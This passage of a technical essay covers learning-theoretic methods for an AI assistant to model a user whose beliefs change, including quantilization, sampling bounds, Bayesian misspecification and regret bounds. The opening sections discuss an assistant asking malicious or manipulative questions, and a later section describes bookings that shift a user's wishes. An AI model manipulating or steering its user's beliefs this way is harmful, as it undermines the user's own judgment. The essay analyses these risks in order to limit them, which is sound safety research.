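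With q = 0.01, the assistant picks from the top 1% of these questions. This makes any question at most 1/q = 100 times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. If one in a million questions from the trusted distribution is malicious, at most one in 10,000 of the questions the assistant asks will be. The same factor limits the expected harm. If the estimate overstates the value of questions from the trusted distribution by k on average, it overstates the value of the assistant's questions by at most k/q on average.

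That limit assumes that the estimate never understates a question's value. Carey extends Taylor's proof to estimates that may be too low by up to c, and the possible loss then grows by (1 − q)c/q, or 99c when q is 0.01. It grows because hidden benefits in the questions the quantilizer discards can offset hidden harms in the ones it keeps, so the trusted distribution looks harmless on average. If there is no limit on how much too low the estimate can be, the only method that still has a guarantee is drawing questions directly from the trusted distribution.

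Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks in which the agent's score differed from the true goal. The quantilizers did better on the true goal than agents that maximised the score. But only the most selective quantilizer did substantially better than plain imitation of human demonstrations, and only on a task with a hopping robot. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. An assistant might therefore gain little from quantilizing compared with simply asking trusted questions.

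The defence depends on Kosoy's assumption that finding a useful question takes much less optimisation power than finding a malicious one. In the example, this holds if one trusted question in 100 is useful and one in a million is malicious. If one in 1,000 were malicious, the same setting could make one in ten of the assistant's questions malicious. The assumption is more plausible for elaborate manipulation than for slanted wording, because people often ask leading questions and a distribution based on their questions would include some.

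The protection also weakens as the assistant asks more questions. If each question has a one in 10,000 chance of being malicious, the chance that at least one of 1,000 questions is malicious can reach about 10%. A sequence of harmless-looking questions could also be manipulative as a whole. If the assistant quantilizes each of three questions separately, a particular sequence can become 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 times as likely as under the trusted distribution. Kosoy has extended quantilization to whole plans, where the possible harm depends on how much more often the plan reaches any state than a trusted policy would. She proved that a computer can find the best such plan efficiently, but only if it already knows how actions change the state. An assistant that has just met its user does not know how questions will affect them, but Kosoy expects it to learn this over time and avoid malicious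 questions more reliably.

### A guarantee that needs no prior

Suppose the assistant draws 1,000 questions at random from a fixed distribution, predicts each answer and then asks the user. It gets 40 wrong, an observed error rate of 0.04. Let ε be its true error rate, the chance that it would wrongly predict the answer to a new question from the same distribution. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent random quantities, limits how misleading the sample can be. For n questions and any margin t,

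probability that ε exceeds the observed rate by t or more ≤ exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives t = √(ln 20 / (2n)), which is about 0.039 for 1,000 questions. So the true error rate is below 0.04 + 0.039 = 0.079 with 95% confidence.

The test requires no prior over the user's beliefs, because the randomness comes from the choice of questions. The user's answers could follow Bayes' rule or no rule at all. The user also doesn't have to match any of the assistant's hypotheses. If none of them fits, the assistant makes many errors in the test and learns that it cannot predict this user. Kosoy wants to use such information to decide which actions are safe.

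The assistant must choose its prediction method before it sees the answers. If it tries 100 methods on the same sample and keeps the best, it has 100 chances to be lucky, and the margin rises to 0.062. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions, and a margin of 0.01 takes about 15,000 even for a single method.

The calculation so far assumes that the user's answers stay fixed. If instead at most 0.5% of them change per day, with each question weighted by its chance of coming up, then at most 5% differ from the original answers after ten days. This adds 0.05 to the limit on the assistant's error rate, raising it from 0.079 to 0.129 in the example.

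An assistant that tests itself every day therefore has to decide how many days of answers to combine. Older answers make the sample larger but may be out of date. If the assistant keeps predicting in the same way and the limit of 0.5% a day holds, the best choices are:

| Questions per day | Days to combine | Margin above the observed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 | 0.134 |
| 100 | 8 | 0.061 |
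| 1,000 | 4 | 0.027 |

Ten questions a day may already be more than most people would put up with, and even at that rate the margin never falls below 0.13, however long the assistant continues.

The limit on daily change is also an assumption about the user, and one change of mind can violate it. A user who stops trusting their usual forecaster may revise every answer about the weather in a single day. The assistant can repeat old questions to measure how fast the answers have changed, but they may change faster tomorrow.

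### The one question that matters

An assistant with a low average error rate can still get a particular question wrong every time. Suppose the user would never accept an outdoor wedding because a guest has a severe pollen allergy, and each draw has a one in 10,000 chance of being the question about allergies. Even if the assistant always got this question wrong, that would add only 0.0001 to its error rate. The question has about a 10% chance of appearing at all in 1,000 draws.

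Weighting errors by the harm they do doesn't solve this. If the harm from a wrong prediction can range from 0 to 100, the margin on the average harm is 100 times as large, or 3.9 per question, which could easily outweigh the benefit of the assistant's help.

Concentrating on dangerous questions helps, but random sampling is still inefficient. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), a paper on training AI models against an imperfect substitute for the intended reward, proves that finding all of K separate kinds of bad output takes on the order of K log K random draws, even from the most favourable distribution. With 1,000 kinds and 1,000 draws, about 368 kinds would remain unseen on average, because many draws repeat earlier ones.

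Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, reaches a related result for two parties who estimate each other's beliefs by sampling. If their beliefs differ only about a state with a probability of one in a million, they may need about a million samples to notice. Nayebi concludes that oversight should focus on the cases that matter most for safety instead of covering everything evenly, which requires the designer to know which cases those are. The committed answer helps when the assistant recognises that a decision is irreversible and knows what it depends on, because it can then ask directly, but an assistant that never thinks of allergies will not ask about them.

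The sampling argument also treats the user's beliefs as a fixed list of questions and answers, at least for a short time. Kosoy acknowledges that this is probably unrealistic, because the answers to two ordinary questions can depend on which is asked first. A user who has just described last summer's ruined picnic might give dry weather a probability of 0.4, but 0.6 if asked about the weather first. She replies that such a user's beliefs have several equally plausible interpretations, and that learning any of them should be good enough.

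That is reasonable when the interpretations lead to similar actions. But here one favours the indoor booking and the other the outdoor one, so an assistant that controls the order can control the result. The assistant could also draw the order at random. The guarantee would then cover its average error over questions and orders, but the user would still have no single answer to the question about the weather.

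Kosoy also points out that even if the assistant is sure how the user would answer, it cannot prove from experience that no counterargument would change the answer. If the scheme needs debate to keep annotations honest, this could undermine the safety guarantee she hopes to base on the sampling argument.

### Predicting several answers at once

If a user might say either yes or no, an assistant that must predict one answer will sometimes be wrong however much it learns. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) lets the learner predict a set of answers instead. Each hypothesis gives every question a set of possible answers, without assigning them probabilities. One example is a messaging app that learns which emojis might suit a conversation.

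A prediction is correct if it includes the answer that the user gives and nothing that the true hypothesis rules out. In symbols, y ∈ α ⊆ h*(x), where x is the question, y the user's answer, α the predicted set and h*(x) the set of answers that the true hypothesis allows. The learner makes an overconfidence mistake if it leaves out the user's answer, and an underconfidence mistake if it includes an answer that the true hypothesis rules out. Because underconfidence counts as a mistake, the learner cannot succeed by always predicting every answer.

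Kosoy proves that, apart from logarithmic factors, the smallest number of mistakes a learner can guarantee over N rounds follows one of three patterns, depending on the class of hypotheses:

- It stays below a constant, however large N is. With k hypotheses, for example, the learner can keep its mistakes to k − 1.
- It grows in proportion to √N.
- It equals N, so the learner may be wrong in every round.

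The middle rate arises even for a simple user. Suppose the user always says yes to one question and may say yes or no to any other, and the assistant doesn't know which question always gets a yes. The assistant makes a mistake if it predicts "yes or no" for that question, or if it predicts only "yes" for another question and the user says no.

The assistant can wait until it has heard "yes" to the same question m times, with no contrary answer, before it predicts only "yes". It then makes at most m mistakes on the exceptional question and at most one on each of the others, and that one only after m + 1 rounds. Over 10,000 rounds with m = 100, it makes at most 199 mistakes, and no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than 100. Choosing predictions at random can lower the expected number of mistakes only by a factor that does not depend on the number of rounds.

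Predicting a set of possible answers suits a fickle user better than predicting a single answer, because the assistant needs no theory of why the user says yes one day and no the next. But if the user might give any answer to any question, the correct prediction is the full set of answers, which doesn't help the assistant choose a booking. The results also assume realizability, so the user must never give an answer that the true hypothesis excludes. Kosoy reports that early attempts to remove this assumption suggest that the usual methods do not work here.

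She studied the problem to find ways of building a model one part at a time. In her post announcing *Ambiguous Online Learning*, she writes that her attempts to get efficient algorithms of this kind from it have produced little so far, and that she is more optimistic about other approaches.

### Watching a user who is still learning

The assistant could also infer what the user wants from their actions instead of asking. Most methods for this assume that the user already acts almost optimally. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) drops that assumption and considers people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone trying different kinds of film. The user receives rewards from a fixed but unknown reward function, while the assistant sees only the user's choices.

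The first model assumes that the user's regret over T rounds, compared with always choosing the best option, is at most f(T), where f grows more slowly than T. The assistant can then recommend whatever the user chose last time. Its regret, measured the same way, is at most 1 + f(T), because it repeats the user's choices one round late and can lose at most 1 in the first round. If f(T) is √T, the assistant's regret is at most 101 after 10,000 rounds, or about 0.01 per round. When the best choice depends on the situation, the assistant repeats the user's last choice in each situation, and the 1 in the bound becomes the number of situations.

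This tells the assistant what to recommend but not how much the user values the alternatives. A user who always books outdoors might value the two events at 1 and 0, or at 0.5 each. They have zero regret either way, so their choices do not distinguish the two cases. In every round, whatever the assistant guesses, its estimate of some value will be off by at least 0.25 in one of the cases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method of prediction can avoid this kind of error. Asking the user how the two events compare could settle which case holds, and such comparisons have their own regret bounds.

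The second model assumes that the user sometimes picks the option they value less. They choose each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × its estimated reward), where β measures how reliably they pick the option they value more. If β is 2, a user who values two events at 0.7 and 0.5 picks the first about 60% of the time. The assistant can infer the difference of 0.2 from how often the user picks each one. If the user's own estimates improve fast enough, the assistant's total error grows only slightly faster than √T. The proof requires that β is known and that the rewards have a fixed sum, and the bound becomes weak if the user rarely tries some option.

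Both models allow the user to be wrong at first, but only about something that stays the same. A fickle user may have no fixed reward function to learn. Repeating their last choice can still work if they change slowly, as in the booking example, but averaging their choices over months would mix choices made in different states of mind.

### The cost of reaching agreement

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people with the same prior must have the same current opinion if each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. An assistant and its user are unlikely to share a prior. Nayebi studies how much they would have to communicate to agree anyway.

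In this model, the parties take turns reporting their expected value for some quantity, and each learns from the other's reports. They agree once their expectations differ by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The distance between their priors, ν, is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they give to each state. If the only states are dry and wet weather, and the user gives dry weather a probability of 0.7 while the assistant gives it 0.3, their probabilities differ by 0.4 for each state, so ν = 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.

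For N parties, M quantities and D possible states of the world, Nayebi proves that agreement can require on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits, however capable the parties are. The requirement rises to MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits for methods in which the parties first construct a common prior and each bit changes the odds between two states by at most a constant factor. The extra term Dν arises because the parties start from different priors. It can be very large, since twenty yes-or-no facts give about a million states and each further fact doubles the number.

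Nayebi also gives a method that always succeeds, using on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages. For one user, one assistant and one quantity, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the second term alone is about 5 million, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. Sending 5 million messages at 100 a day would take about 140 years.

These are worst cases for parties with unlimited computing power. For parties that have to estimate each other's beliefs by sampling, Nayebi's upper bound on the time needed grows exponentially with the number of states. In one example with very loose tolerances, it exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. The bound applies to one method, and agreement could be much faster in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

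Nayebi recommends agreeing on a small number of objectives. The assistant can also ask for less information about each one. To book an event, it needs to know only whether the user's credence is above 0.5, which takes one bit a day. Nayebi's framework allows this, since the parties can try to agree on the best action instead of on every probability.

The model fits a fickle user poorly in two ways. Each party in it updates rationally from a fixed prior, so it does not cover a user who changes their mind for no reason partway through the exchange. It also counts any agreement as a success, even if the user has adopted the assistant's opinion. Under Kosoy's standard, information must flow mainly from the user to the assistant, which has to learn the user's beliefs without bringing them closer to its own.

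## Modelling the changes with a prior

The learner that predicted the runs of coin flips so badly considered only hypotheses in which the coin's bias was fixed. The obvious Bayesian fix is to add hypotheses in which the user changes. The assistant then has a prior over how a user's beliefs might change, and it updates this prior like any other.

### A user with two moods

Statisticians often model irregular change with a hidden state that occasionally jumps. Suppose the assistant books each morning, and each evening the user says whether they wanted the outdoor event that day. In a bright mood the user says yes with probability 0.9, and in a gloomy mood with probability 0.2. Each night there is a 0.05 chance that the mood changes. The assistant never sees the mood, but it can keep track of b, its probability that the mood is bright, in two steps:

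1. In the evening it applies Bayes' rule. A yes multiplies the odds of a bright mood by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and a no divides them by 0.8/0.1 = 8.
2. Overnight it allows for a jump, replacing b with 0.95b + 0.05(1 − b).

The second step keeps b between 0.05 and 0.95 each morning, however many answers agree. After a long run of one answer, two contrary answers in a row are enough to reverse the assistant's booking. (The fixed-share algorithm uses a similar overnight step without assuming that the user jumps at random.)

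### What a small prior weight costs

The assistant can mix this hypothesis with others. Let a be the prior weight of some hypothesis H, and let P(E) and H(E) be the probabilities that the mixture and H give to a whole sequence of answers E. Since P(E) is a weighted sum that includes a × H(E), it is at least that large. The log loss on a sequence is minus the logarithm of the probability given to it, so

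log loss of the mixture ≤ log loss of H + ln(1/a)

If H has a weight of 0.01, the mixture's total loss exceeds H's by at most 4.6, however many answers the user gives. This is a regret bound with H as the comparator, and it holds for every sequence of answers, even if no hypothesis on the list is true.

*Bayesian learning* (de Heide, 2021) uses the same inequality to apply a theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. The theorem implies that if H is true, the assistant's probabilities for everything the user might say in future converge to the true ones with probability one. This holds for any nonzero weight on H, however small.

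When H is true, the inequality also implies that the squared differences between the assistant's probability of a yes and the true probability add up to at most ln(1/a)/2 on average. If a correct booking is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the assistant's expected regret over T days, against a comparator that uses H from the start, is at most √(2T ln(1/a)). With a = 0.01 and T = 10,000, this bound is about 303, or 0.03 a day.

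The convergence holds only for the course of action the assistant follows. As *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* points out, the assistant may stay wrong about what would have happened if it had acted differently.

### Nearly certain of the wrong user

If the prior leaves out the jumps, the assistant considers only two possible users, one who says yes with probability 0.9 every day and one who says yes with probability 0.2 every day. It gives each a prior probability of one half. The real user alternates between ten days of yes and ten days of no.

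Each yes moves the log odds by ln 4.5 = 1.50 towards the 0.9 hypothesis, and each no moves them by ln 8 = 2.08 towards the 0.2 hypothesis. The real user says yes half the time, so the log odds drift towards the 0.2 hypothesis by an average of (2.08 − 1.50)/2 = 0.29 per answer. After the first ten days the assistant gives odds of 3.4 million to 1 for the 0.9 hypothesis. By day 20 it gives odds of 315 to 1 for the 0.2 hypothesis. From day 52 it never favours the 0.9 hypothesis again, and after 200 days its odds for the 0.2 hypothesis are about 10²⁵ to 1. It books indoors every day and is wrong on half of the days.

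| Hypothesis | Average log loss per answer | Wrong bookings in 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| Yes with probability 0.9 | 1.20 | 10 |
| Yes with probability 0.2 | 0.92 | 10 |
| Two moods with jumps | 0.47 | 4 |

The assistant becomes certain of 0.2 only because 0.9 fits worse. It could detect the poor fit from its average log loss, which is 0.92 per answer but would be 0.50 if the user really said yes a fifth of the time. Bayes' rule does not include this check, so a designer would have to add it.

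If the designer instead gives the two-mood hypothesis a weight of 0.01 and splits the rest between the two steady users, the two-mood hypothesis has more than 90% of the weight by the fifth "no". The truth is still not on the list, since the real user changes on a fixed schedule, but the assistant does fairly well because one hypothesis is close enough to be useful. Booking by yesterday's answer would do better still, with two wrong bookings in 20 days. Misspecification, the absence of the truth from the list, can do a little harm or a lot, and the assistant cannot tell which from the size of the posterior.

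### When bookings change the answers

Robert Berk showed in 1966 that if the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution that a Bayesian's hypotheses don't include, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This divergence is the expected extra log loss per observation from predicting with the hypothesis instead of the true distribution. If several hypotheses tie, the posterior may keep shifting among them forever. For example, an assistant that considers only 0.8 and 0.2 as the probability that a user answers "yes" will never settle on either if the user answers like a fair coin.

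An assistant also affects what it observes, so the best-fitting hypothesis can depend on what it does. Economists describe the actions it could settle on as Berk-Nash equilibria. An action is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if it is best under some belief confined to the hypotheses that best fit the data that action produces. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021) prove in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* that a Bayesian's actions can settle only on a stricter kind, the uniform equilibrium. Such an action must remain best whichever of the best-fitting hypotheses the learner comes to believe, with some leeway where hypotheses differ only about actions not taken.

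In one of their examples, a seller chooses low or high output without realising that a competitor sees the choice and reacts to it. While the seller keeps output low, the competitor usually produces a lot, and the seller concludes that raising output would not pay. High output would earn 2.33 per period instead of 1.83, but the seller may never find out.

An assistant can get stuck in the same way. Suppose a user wants an outdoor event on 80% of days if they keep going to outdoor events, but on only 40% if they keep going to indoor ones. The assistant believes that its bookings don't affect what the user wants. Whichever kind of event it keeps booking, it sees that the user wants that kind on most days, so it continues. The outdoor habit matches the user's wishes more often, but partly because it has changed them, so whether it serves the user better depends on the standard used to judge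 it. With either habit, the assistant influences the user by accident, even though it has no incentive to do so.

A learner whose prior excludes the truth may never settle on one action. Fudenberg and colleagues describe a monopolist whose customers value a product at anything from 3 to 7, with all values equally likely. The monopolist believes that the range is either 0 to 8 or 2 to 10. At a price of 5, half of the customers buy, while the two hypotheses predict 3/8 and 5/8, so they fit equally well. A run of poor sales eventually convinces the monopolist of the lower range, for which the best price is 4. At that price three quarters of customers buy, exactly as the higher range predicts, so the monopolist moves back towards a price of 5 and the price never converges.

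These theorems assume that each action always has the same distribution of outcomes. A fickle user breaks that assumption too, so a designer cannot count on a misspecified assistant reaching even a bad equilibrium.

### Changes of mind that are coherent

Some irregular changes in belief fit into Bayesian theory. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued that people may revise a belief without learning anything for certain. Suppose a user gives clouds a probability of 0.4. They give dry weather a probability of 0.4 if it is cloudy and 0.9 if it is clear, which makes 0.7 overall. A glimpse of the sky at dusk then leaves them 80% sure of clouds, but certain of nothing new. Under Jeffrey's rule, their new probability of dry weather is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.5.

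Jeffrey's wider position, radical probabilism, does not require changes of belief to follow a formula. A person may think something over and change their mind without being able to cite any evidence. The usual betting argument for Bayes' rule does not rule this out, because it assumes that a bookmaker knows in advance how the person will update, and the bookmaker cannot learn this from someone who cannot foresee their own change of mind.

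The user's present credence must still equal the credence they expect, on average, to have tomorrow. *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism* (Skyrms, 2006) shows that anyone who violates this constraint is open to a sure loss. Take the user who gives project A a 0.7 chance of being good, but expects tomorrow's credence to be 0.8 or 0.2 with equal chance, an average of 0.5. A bookmaker sells them a ticket for 0.70 that pays 1 if A is good. The bookmaker also pays them 0.50 for a promise to hand over, tomorrow, whatever the ticket is then worth to them, either 0.80 or 0.20. Tomorrow the bookmaker collects that sum and uses it to buy back the ticket, so the user loses 0.20 whether their credence rises or falls. A user who expects to learn the truth tomorrow is safe, because their expected credence is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, the same as their present credence.

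A user who meets the condition also counts as a Bayesian in an extended sense. Their credence in a claim today is y, conditional on their credence tomorrow being y, so they treat tomorrow's opinion as evidence and update on it. The assistant doesn't need to know what causes the change. But Skyrms derives this for claims whose truth is eventually revealed, so that all bets can be settled. That assumption is reasonable for claims about the weather, but much less so for claims like "I would be happier as a poet".

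For a single standing question, coherence also limits how much the user's credence can move. The expected squared changes in a coherent user's credence add up to the expected squared distance between the first credence and the last. For a user who starts at 0.7, that is at most 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The expected total movement over T days is then at most √(0.21T), or about 46 in 10,000 days. If the assistant assigns each day's work to project A or B using yesterday's credence, its regret against using today's credence is again at most the total movement, so its expected regret averages less than 0.005 a day. These expectations are calculated from the user's own beliefs, so the figure is only as reliable as the user's calibration. The bound also does not apply to daily weather, because each day's weather is a new question.

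The assistant can use the same calculation to test whether a user is fickle. Three credences are too few to show this, but a user who swings between 0.7 and 0.3 every day on one standing question has squared changes that sum to 16 after 100 days. A coherent user would have assigned a probability of at most 0.21/16, or 1.3%, to this much movement.

In the long run, a coherent user's credence in a fixed claim must settle down. If the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive possibilities can be added up, this follows from a standard theorem on martingales, which are sequences whose expected next value equals the present one. Some philosophers reject this assumption because it corresponds to making infinitely many bets at once. Skyrms credits Zabell's *It All Adds Up* (2002) with recovering a version of the result for a person who can make only finitely many bets at each time. Radical probabilism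 thus permits almost any single change of mind, but not endless swings of the same size. A fickle user in Kosoy's sense need not respect that limit, and even a user who does may settle on something false.

### Distrust that looks like irrationality

A user may also seem to break Bayes' rule because they do not fully believe what they hear. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, give the example of a text message asking for money. A relative who needs help sends such a message with probability 2/3, and one who does not need it with probability 1/3. For an acquaintance, the probabilities are 0.0002 and 0.0001. The ratio is 2 to 1 in both cases, so Bayes' rule gives the same update, but most people would suspect a scam if the message came from the acquaintance.

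Noor and Yang start from a set of conditions that together characterise Bayesian updating, and drop only the one under which these ratios are all that matters. They prove that the person then updates by Bayes' rule on a mixture

τσ + (1 − τ)ρ

where σ is the source as described to them, ρ is their alternative theory of where the message came from, and τ is their trust in the description. Suppose τ is 0.99 and a scammer always asks for money. If need and no need were equally likely beforehand, a relative's message raises the probability of need to 0.66, while an acquaintance's message raises it only to 0.502.

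This result means that an assistant can learn to model some puzzling reactions. A user who dismisses an alarming forecast may distrust the forecaster, and the assistant can estimate that distrust from the user's reactions to other forecasts. But distrust cannot explain the departures from Bayes' rule in several well-known models of biased updating, which satisfy the condition about ratios but violate one of the others.

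The representation also requires τ and ρ to stay the same across the sources the user might face. If a dishonest sender adapts the lie to the source being imitated, there may be no single ρ that fits. If a user trusts a forecaster one week and not the next, τ changes, which brings back the original problem, now for trust instead of beliefs. The representation also doesn't apply when a belief changes without a message, because there is then no source to distrust.

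### Trusting a later self

Skyrms's condition amounts to complete trust in one's later beliefs. A sensible user would place this trust in beliefs formed after sleeping on the question, but not in beliefs formed after being drugged. The user therefore needs a reason to trust the process that produces the later beliefs.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that one decision-maker trusts another, who may be the same agent later, if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The definition is relative to a stated set of possible modifications. It covers a person deciding whether to rely on an AI system, and an AI system deciding whether to leave a person's choices alone. An assistant that would rather alter the user's future self than serve it does not trust that future self in this sense.

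Their theorems concern agents that follow updateless decision theory, which means they choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before observing anything. An agent that picks its whole policy at once has no reason to modify itself, provided that rewards depend only on its outward behaviour. This result is close to trivial, because the agent decides only once and never has to rely on another version of itself.

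The more useful case is an agent that makes each choice separately. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other self will press red with probability 0.7, pressing red has an expected value of $3.50 and pressing green $3, so it presses red. Both selves want the same thing but still do badly, and each would gain from controlling the other.

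Demski and colleagues prove that the agent has no reason to modify itself if such coordination failures are absent and it knows that its later choices will follow the same decision rule, even if it does not know what those choices will be. They admit that one assumption is rather strong, because the agent must estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it already knew the choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. The proof also limits each self-modification to a single later choice.

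These theorems assume that the selves share one prior and one utility function. A fickle user's selves may share neither, so the theorems do not justify trust between Monday's user and Tuesday's. They do show how much even like-minded selves need to know about each other. In the two-project example, whether to wait depended on the probability that tomorrow's self would choose correctly. The theorems do not give that probability, so an assistant would have to get it from the user.

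### Would a broad enough prior do?

A defender of the Bayesian method can answer each of these failures by adding a hypothesis to the prior, and the user with two moods needed only one. But the designer has to favour some patterns over others for the assistant to learn anything. If the prior gives equal weight to every possible sequence of daily answers, the assistant's probability of a yes stays at one half, whatever the user has said so far.

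Open-minded Bayesianism, which the philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn developed, lets the learner add hypotheses as people think of them. One version reserves some prior weight for a "catch-all", which stands for every hypothesis that nobody has formulated yet. De Heide shows that if only a limited number of new hypotheses ever arrive, the learner still converges to the truth once the truth is among them. It may not converge if new hypotheses keep arriving. Suppose the user says yes at random half the time, and each new hypothesis predicts that the next answer will certainly be yes. If the assistant gives each new hypothesis a weight of 0.6, its probability for yes could be 0.6 or more on infinitely many days.

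Requiring new hypotheses to account for past answers does not prevent this, because people can design a hypothesis to fit those answers. After 20 answers, the true hypothesis assigns the observed sequence a probability of about one in a million, while a hypothesis that someone wrote afterwards can assign it a probability of 1. Even with a prior of one in a million, the new hypothesis then gets about half of the posterior.

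De Heide fixes this by giving a new hypothesis no credit for old data. The learner treats the hypothesis as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as the learner itself did, and takes the hypothesis's prior weight from the limited amount held by the catch-all. This restores a guarantee of convergence. Someone must still think of the right hypothesis, and de Heide deliberately sets aside the question of where hypotheses come from.

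A long list of hypotheses adds only modestly to the total log loss, by at most ln(1,000,000) = 13.8 if the prior is spread evenly over a million of them. Computing with the list is harder. The two-mood model needs little computation because the assistant has to store only one number, but a mood with 20 yes-or-no features has about a million possible states. If any state can follow any other, the overnight step involves about a trillion terms. Richer models soon need more computation than is available, so the assistant is again limited to hypotheses simple enough for it to compute.

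The weights in the prior matter as well. If the designer of the two-mood model sets the nightly chance of a jump at 0.001 instead of 0.05, the assistant becomes so sure of each mood that it needs four noes or five yeses to change its booking. It then makes nine wrong bookings in 20 days instead of four. An assistant that gives each jump rate a prior of one half will learn from the evidence which one predicts better, and its total log loss will be at most ln 2 = 0.69 higher than if it had used the better rate from the start.

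Evidence may come too late when a decision is irreversible. Suppose paying a deposit gains 1 if the user does not change their mind, and loses 500 if they do. An assistant that assigns probability 0.01 to a sudden change of mind expects to lose about 4 by paying, while one that assigns probability 0.001 expects to gain about 0.5. If this user has never changed their mind before, a few months of daily answers will give little evidence about which probability is more accurate.

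## Bounding regret against a fixed or a moving target

A Bayesian assistant is guaranteed to do well only if some hypothesis in its prior closely matches the real user. Online learning, the study of repeated decisions under arbitrary payoffs, drops that requirement. Its theorems hold for every sequence of payoffs, even one that an adversary picks to defeat the assistant, so the designer needs no theory of why the user's beliefs change. However, the basic guarantee is only that the assistant will do about as well as if it had taken the best single action every day.

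### The best fixed action

Suppose the assistant chooses among K actions each morning, and each evening the user says what every action would have been worth that day, from 0 to 1. The Hedge algorithm, also called exponential weights, gives each action a weight that starts at 1. Every evening it multiplies each weight by exp(−η × loss), where the loss is 1 minus the action's value and η is a small positive number called the learning rate. The next morning it picks an action at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. This is Bayes' rule with exp(−η × loss) in place of the likelihood, although Hedge does not predict what the user will say.

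Let L be the assistant's expected total loss over T days, and L* the total loss of the best fixed action. The weights add up to K at the start. At the end they add up to at least exp(−ηL*), because the best action's own weight is that large. Hoeffding's inequality implies that each evening the sum shrinks to at most exp(−η × the assistant's expected loss that day + η²/8) times its previous size. Putting these facts together and taking logarithms gives

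L − L* ≤ ln K / η + ηT/8

With η = √(8 ln K / T), the right-hand side is √(T ln K / 2). For two actions and 1,000 days this comes to 18.6, or less than 0.02 a day.

Suppose action A is worth 1 to a user and action B is worth 0 for 500 days, and then the values swap for another 500 days. Either fixed action earns 500, while following the user earns 1,000. Hedge earns 499.5, slightly less than the 500 expected from tossing a coin each day. Its regret is 0.5 against the best fixed action and 500.5 against following the user. A builds up a lead of 500 points in the first half, and Hedge does not favour B until B has made up the whole lead. Even after the user has wanted B for 400 days, Hedge chooses B with a probability of only about 0.0006.

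### A limited number of switches

*Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013), a paper on data compression, credits Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth with first treating the case where the best action changes over time. Their fixed-share algorithm adds one step to Hedge. After each evening's update, it takes a fraction α of every action's probability and divides the total equally among all K actions. This keeps every action's probability at or above α/K, so an action that starts to do well does not first have to offset all its earlier losses.

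Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, prove a bound against any comparator that switches actions m times:

regret ≤ (1/η) × [(m + 1) ln K + m ln(1/α) + (T − 1 − m) ln(1/(1 − α))] + ηT/8

With no switches and α = 0, this is Hedge's bound. For two actions and 1,000 days, the best settings of α and η give:

| Switches by the comparator | Bound on regret | Bound per day |
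|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.6 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 68 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 178 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 444 | 0.44 |

The user who swaps once therefore gets at least 932 of the possible 1,000. After the swap, the algorithm takes about four weeks to shift to B. Choosing by coin toss never loses more than 500 against any comparator, so the bound is useless beyond about 140 switches.

Booking by yesterday's answer would lose only a point or two with this user, but it does badly when answers are noisy. Suppose the user wants A on a random 60% of days in the first half and B on a random 60% in the second. Yesterday's answer then matches today's wish only 52% of the time, so booking by it earns about 520 points. The comparator that switches once averages 600, so fixed share averages at least 532.

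The designer needs to know T and the number of switches in advance to choose α and η. If the designer prepares for 100 switches and the user makes one, the bound is about 280 instead of 68. If the designer prepares for one and the user makes 100, the bound exceeds 500 and guarantees nothing. *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) describes AdaNormalHedge, a method by Luo and Schapire that has a comparable guarantee and needs no tuning.

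Fixed share also limits regret within shorter periods. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that with suitable settings, its regret over any stretch of up to τ days, against the best fixed action for that stretch, is at most √(τ ln(eKτ) / 2). For two actions and stretches of up to 100 days, that is about 18. The bound applies to each stretch separately, so good results over the previous year can't offset a bad month. But it is weak over short periods. For a single week it allows regret of about 3.6, while choosing by coin toss would give at most 3.5.

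### A budget for change

So far we have assumed that the user says each evening what every action would have been worth. If the assistant instead learns only how well its chosen action turned out, it faces a bandit problem and must sometimes try an action that looks worse to find out whether that action has improved.

*Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) measures dynamic regret, for which the comparator takes the best action each day. If the payoffs are values according to the user's current beliefs, and actions have no later effects, dynamic regret is the sum of Bellman errors in Kosoy's game. Besbes and colleagues allow expected payoffs to change any number of times but limit the total size of the changes. The largest change in any action's expected payoff from one day to the next, summed over all days,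 must not exceed a variation budget V.

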